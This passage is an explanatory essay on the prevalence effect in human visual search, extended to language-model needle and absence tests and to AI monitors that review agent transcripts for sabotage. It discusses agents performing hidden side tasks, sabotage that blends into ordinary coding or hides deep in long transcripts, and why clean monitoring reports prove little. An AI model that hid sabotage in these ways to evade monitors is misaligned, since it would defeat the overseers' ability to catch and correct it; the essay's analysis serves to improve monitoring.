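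Real airport screeners also did better when there was more to find. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners viewed five sets of X-rayed bags, and only the fourth set contained many weapons. They detected a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since the set with many weapons came late.

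### Why people miss rare targets

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that prevalence changed people's decision criterion and quitting threshold, but not how well they could distinguish targets from other items. The decision criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before calling an item a target. The quitting threshold determines how long the person searches before answering "absent". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

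A stricter criterion can be perfectly sensible. Suppose the evidence in each display follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and displays with a target score $d'$ higher on average. If a share $p$ of displays contain a target, a person makes the fewest errors by answering "present" only when the evidence exceeds

$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table shows the result for $d' = 3$.

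| Displays with a target | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% |

At 1% prevalence this ideal decision maker misses about half of the targets, more than the 30% that people missed in 2005. The rule gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm, which is wrong when the target is cancer or sabotage.

The criterion can't explain everything, because the people in the 2005 experiment made hardly any false alarms at any prevalence. Early quitting probably accounts for many of the misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. Some misses may also happen because people who have pressed "absent" many times in a row press it again too quickly. In one experiment, people caught such mistakes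 when they could correct their last answer.

Mind wandering may matter more than either setting. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The finding is new and relies on people's own reports of what they were thinking about.

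### Inserting known targets

The effect is hard to remove. According to Becker and colleagues, it persisted when earlier researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at yet. It disappeared when people were asked which item most resembled the target, but returned when they also had to say whether that item was the target, which is the decision an audit requires.

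*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to make people miss fewer rare targets. The one that worked interrupted the search with bursts of displays in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. It also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues mixed 50 displays with a known T, followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary ones. People then found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already train and monitor screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons into real bags.

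The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for both a T and an O. When every inserted target was a T, they got no better at finding the O, and when every inserted target was an O, they got no better at finding the T. The eye-tracking results suggest this was because inserted targets directed people's attention to letters that resembled the target they had seen most often, rather than making them inspect more letters. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

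### When a model may answer "none"

In their ONERULER test, Kim and colleagues let language models report that a target was absent. They hid "magic numbers" in books in 26 languages, at four lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 50 examples of each task per language and length. They added one sentence to the usual question, telling the model to answer "none" if no such number existed.

In the single-needle version, the text always contained the number, yet the added sentence lowered average accuracy by 32% at 128,000 tokens. Models often answered "none" anyway. OpenAI's o3-mini-high was especially prone to this, and it wrote more reasoning before its wrong answers than before its right ones. At the longest length, it scored 67% across the needle tasks in English and 92% in Polish, so length alone can't explain its failures.

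The extra sentence gave an unsure model another answer to choose, but did not make the needle harder to find. A change in prevalence similarly shifts a person's criterion for reporting a target. Part of a high score on the standard test may therefore come from questions where the model is unsure but has only one plausible number to give as an answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added option makes models too cautious, or that developers train models on needle tests that lack this option.

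Models also made the opposite error in another version, where the text contained four numbers for other words. The correct answer was "none", but models often returned one of the four. A tester has to report both error rates, because a model that always answers "none" would score 100% on this version and zero on the other.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published scores for the current ones. GPT-5 mini still showed the trade-off. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told it not to make anything up, it more often labeled facts that were in Balzac's novels as missing.

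Attention gives no simple signal that the needle is absent, because its shares add up to 1 either way. For example, a lookalike that scores 8 among about 550 filler tokens that score 0 gets the same 84% share as a needle that scores 12 among 30,000 of them. A large share means only that something matched better than the rest of the text, so the model still has to check, perhaps in later layers, whether it matched well enough.

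### Noticing deleted text

Sometimes the target is an omission. An organiser asks an agent to book a first-aid tent for the summer fair, and the agent never does. No step in the transcript is wrong, and a monitor can detect the problem only by comparing what happened with what should have happened.

AbsenceBench, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests a simple form of this. The model gets a document and a copy with some lines deleted, and has to list the missing lines. The score, called F1, penalises both omissions and false reports:

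$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of missing lines that the model lists, $FP$ the number of lines it wrongly lists, and $FN$ the number of missing lines it leaves out. If ten lines are missing and the model lists ten, seven of them correctly, it scores 70%. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models scored about 70% in 2025, although their scores on needle tests were nearly perfect. Written reasoning raised scores by 7.9%.

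A deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy for the question to match. Finding it is like searching for a plain circle among crossed ones, where the target lacks a feature that all the others have. The model does have the original, though, and could check it line by line against the copy, whereas a monitor looking for the missing tent has only the instruction and no original to compare.

Tong and colleagues repeated the test with later models on contracts, code changes and worked mathematics problems, deleting a tenth of the lines. They also ran the reverse task, in which the model had to list added lines. GPT-5.2 did best in most conditions, ahead of Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. When they damaged the text by putting spaces inside words, scores fell, then partly recovered as the damage became more regular. The drop was larger for deleted lines than for added ones. Written reasoning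 helped GPT-5.2 on damaged contracts but mostly didn't help Gemini. None of these is its developer's newest model, and the best current models might do the task easily on undamaged text.

### Whether AI monitors have a prevalence effect

Martin and Roger, Yang and colleagues, and METR didn't test this in their studies of monitors, because none of them varied how often harmful transcripts appeared while keeping the transcripts the same. The human results are a poor guide, because a monitor that reads each transcript in a fresh context carries over nothing from the harmless ones before it and doesn't lose concentration as people do.

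A monitor could still develop something like the prevalence effect in other ways. It may have learned from its training or its prompt that sabotage is rare. It could also form that expectation while reviewing many transcripts in one conversation, or a single long transcript in which one harmful step may follow a thousand harmless ones. When Martin and Roger padded their transcripts, they made the text longer and harmful steps rarer, so part of the loss they measured might be a prevalence effect.

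Even the direction of rarity's effect is uncertain. People usually miss more targets when targets are rare, but David Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people started to apply those labels to milder cases. Feedback may explain the difference, although Dewis and colleagues gave none and still found more misses. A monitor has to judge what counts as misconduct as well as search for it, so rarity could make it either less or more likely to flag a case.

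A tester could easily settle this by having the monitor review 100 transcripts in each of three conversations, of which 50, 10 and 1 are harmful, respectively. The tester would then compare the monitor's scores for the same transcripts, placed at the same points in all three.

### An audit of 100,000 transcripts

When sabotage is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false even if rarity doesn't affect its error rates. Suppose 10 of 100,000 transcripts contain sabotage, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. It flags 9 of the 10 and about 2,000 of the 99,990 harmless transcripts. Reviewers get about 2,009 transcripts, of which 9 are real cases.

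| Recall | False positive rate | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Flags per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9 | 1 | 2,000 | 223 |
| 60% | 2% | 6 | 4 | 2,000 | 334 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 4 | 100 | 18 |

If recall drops to 60%, perhaps because the transcripts are longer or the sabotage blends in better, the number of missed cases rises from one to four. The auditor would hardly notice, because the total number of flags falls only from 2,009 to 2,006, while the number of false alarms typically varies by about 44 in either direction by chance.

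A developer may also choose the lower recall. If the monitor's scores follow bell curves, tightening the threshold until the false positive rate falls from 2% to 0.1% lowers recall from 90% to 60%. At ten minutes per flag, it also cuts the reviewers' work from 335 hours to 18. People also adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, but the developer does so on purpose.

Such a low rate is hard to measure. METR tested how well monitors catch agents that carry out a hidden side task, and set its thresholds at a 5% false positive rate. It points out that even with 120 harmless runs, about six determine the threshold, and some of its margins of error spanned about 50 percentage points. At a 0.1% false positive rate, 120 runs would usually contain no false alarms.

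The human reviewers may well show a prevalence effect. Nine real cases among 2,009 flags is a prevalence of 0.45%, close to the rate of cancer in mammography. If the reviewers missed 30% of the real cases, as the mammographers did in the clinic, they would recognise about six of the nine.

### How much a clean report proves

Suppose the audit ends with no confirmed case. If the whole process catches each case with probability $r$, independently of the others, $k$ cases all escape with probability

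$$(1-r)^k$$

The table shows what a clean report can rule out.

| Chance of catching each case | Chance that ten cases all escape | Largest number of cases with at least a 5% chance of all escaping |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost zero | 1 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 3 |
| 30% | 3% | 8 |
| 5% | 60% | 58 |

The 5% figure is the recall that Martin and Roger measured for a model without extended thinking when the firewall steps lay deep inside a padded transcript. At that rate, an audit of ten cases of sabotage would more likely than not find none of them. This assumes the cases are independent, which real ones may not be. An agent that hides its sabotage the same way every time could escape detection every time.

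Average recall can hide this weakness. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of attacks that stand out and 5% of those that blend in. If nine tenths of the test attacks stand out, its measured recall is about 89%, but its recall in use is 5% if all the real attacks blend in.

OpenAI's March 2026 account of its internal monitoring is nearly a clean report. According to IT Brief UK, the monitoring covered five months and tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest level. With 20 million sessions, for example, 1,000 alerts would be one in 20,000. This is good evidence against frequent, blatant sabotage but much weaker evidence against sabotage that resembles ordinary coding, because OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.4, one of the models that missed more subtle actions in Martin and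 Roger's long transcripts.

OpenAI's monitor could read the agents' reasoning, which should help. METR found that when GPT-5 completed a hidden side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without seeing its reasoning and 80% of the time with it. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 72% to 78%), though monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic use what GovAI calls offline monitoring, in which a monitor reviews an agent's actions after they have happened and people examine what it flags. As far as GovAI knows, no other developer has published information about such a system. A harmful transcript has to pass several stages before anyone acts on it:

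$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{monitored}) \times P(\text{flagged}) \times P(\text{reaches a person}) \times P(\text{escalated})$$

Each factor is conditional on the one before. If the factors were, for example, 99.9%, 90%, 80% and 70%, the whole process would catch about 50% of cases, although a developer could truthfully report 90% recall for its monitor.

GovAI recommends that developers publish figures for most of this chain: the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends publishing the delay between an attack and its detection, since offline monitoring can't stop an action that has already happened. Finally, it recommends making synthetic attacks resemble those a model might attempt, because otherwise the other figures are weak evidence of how well monitoring would catch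 real sabotage.

A clean report would be evidence against subtle sabotage only if the developer hid subtle synthetic attacks among the real transcripts, at realistic lengths and positions, and published recall on them separately. The hidden attacks might also keep reviewers alert, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who mostly see blatant attacks would improve only at finding blatant ones.
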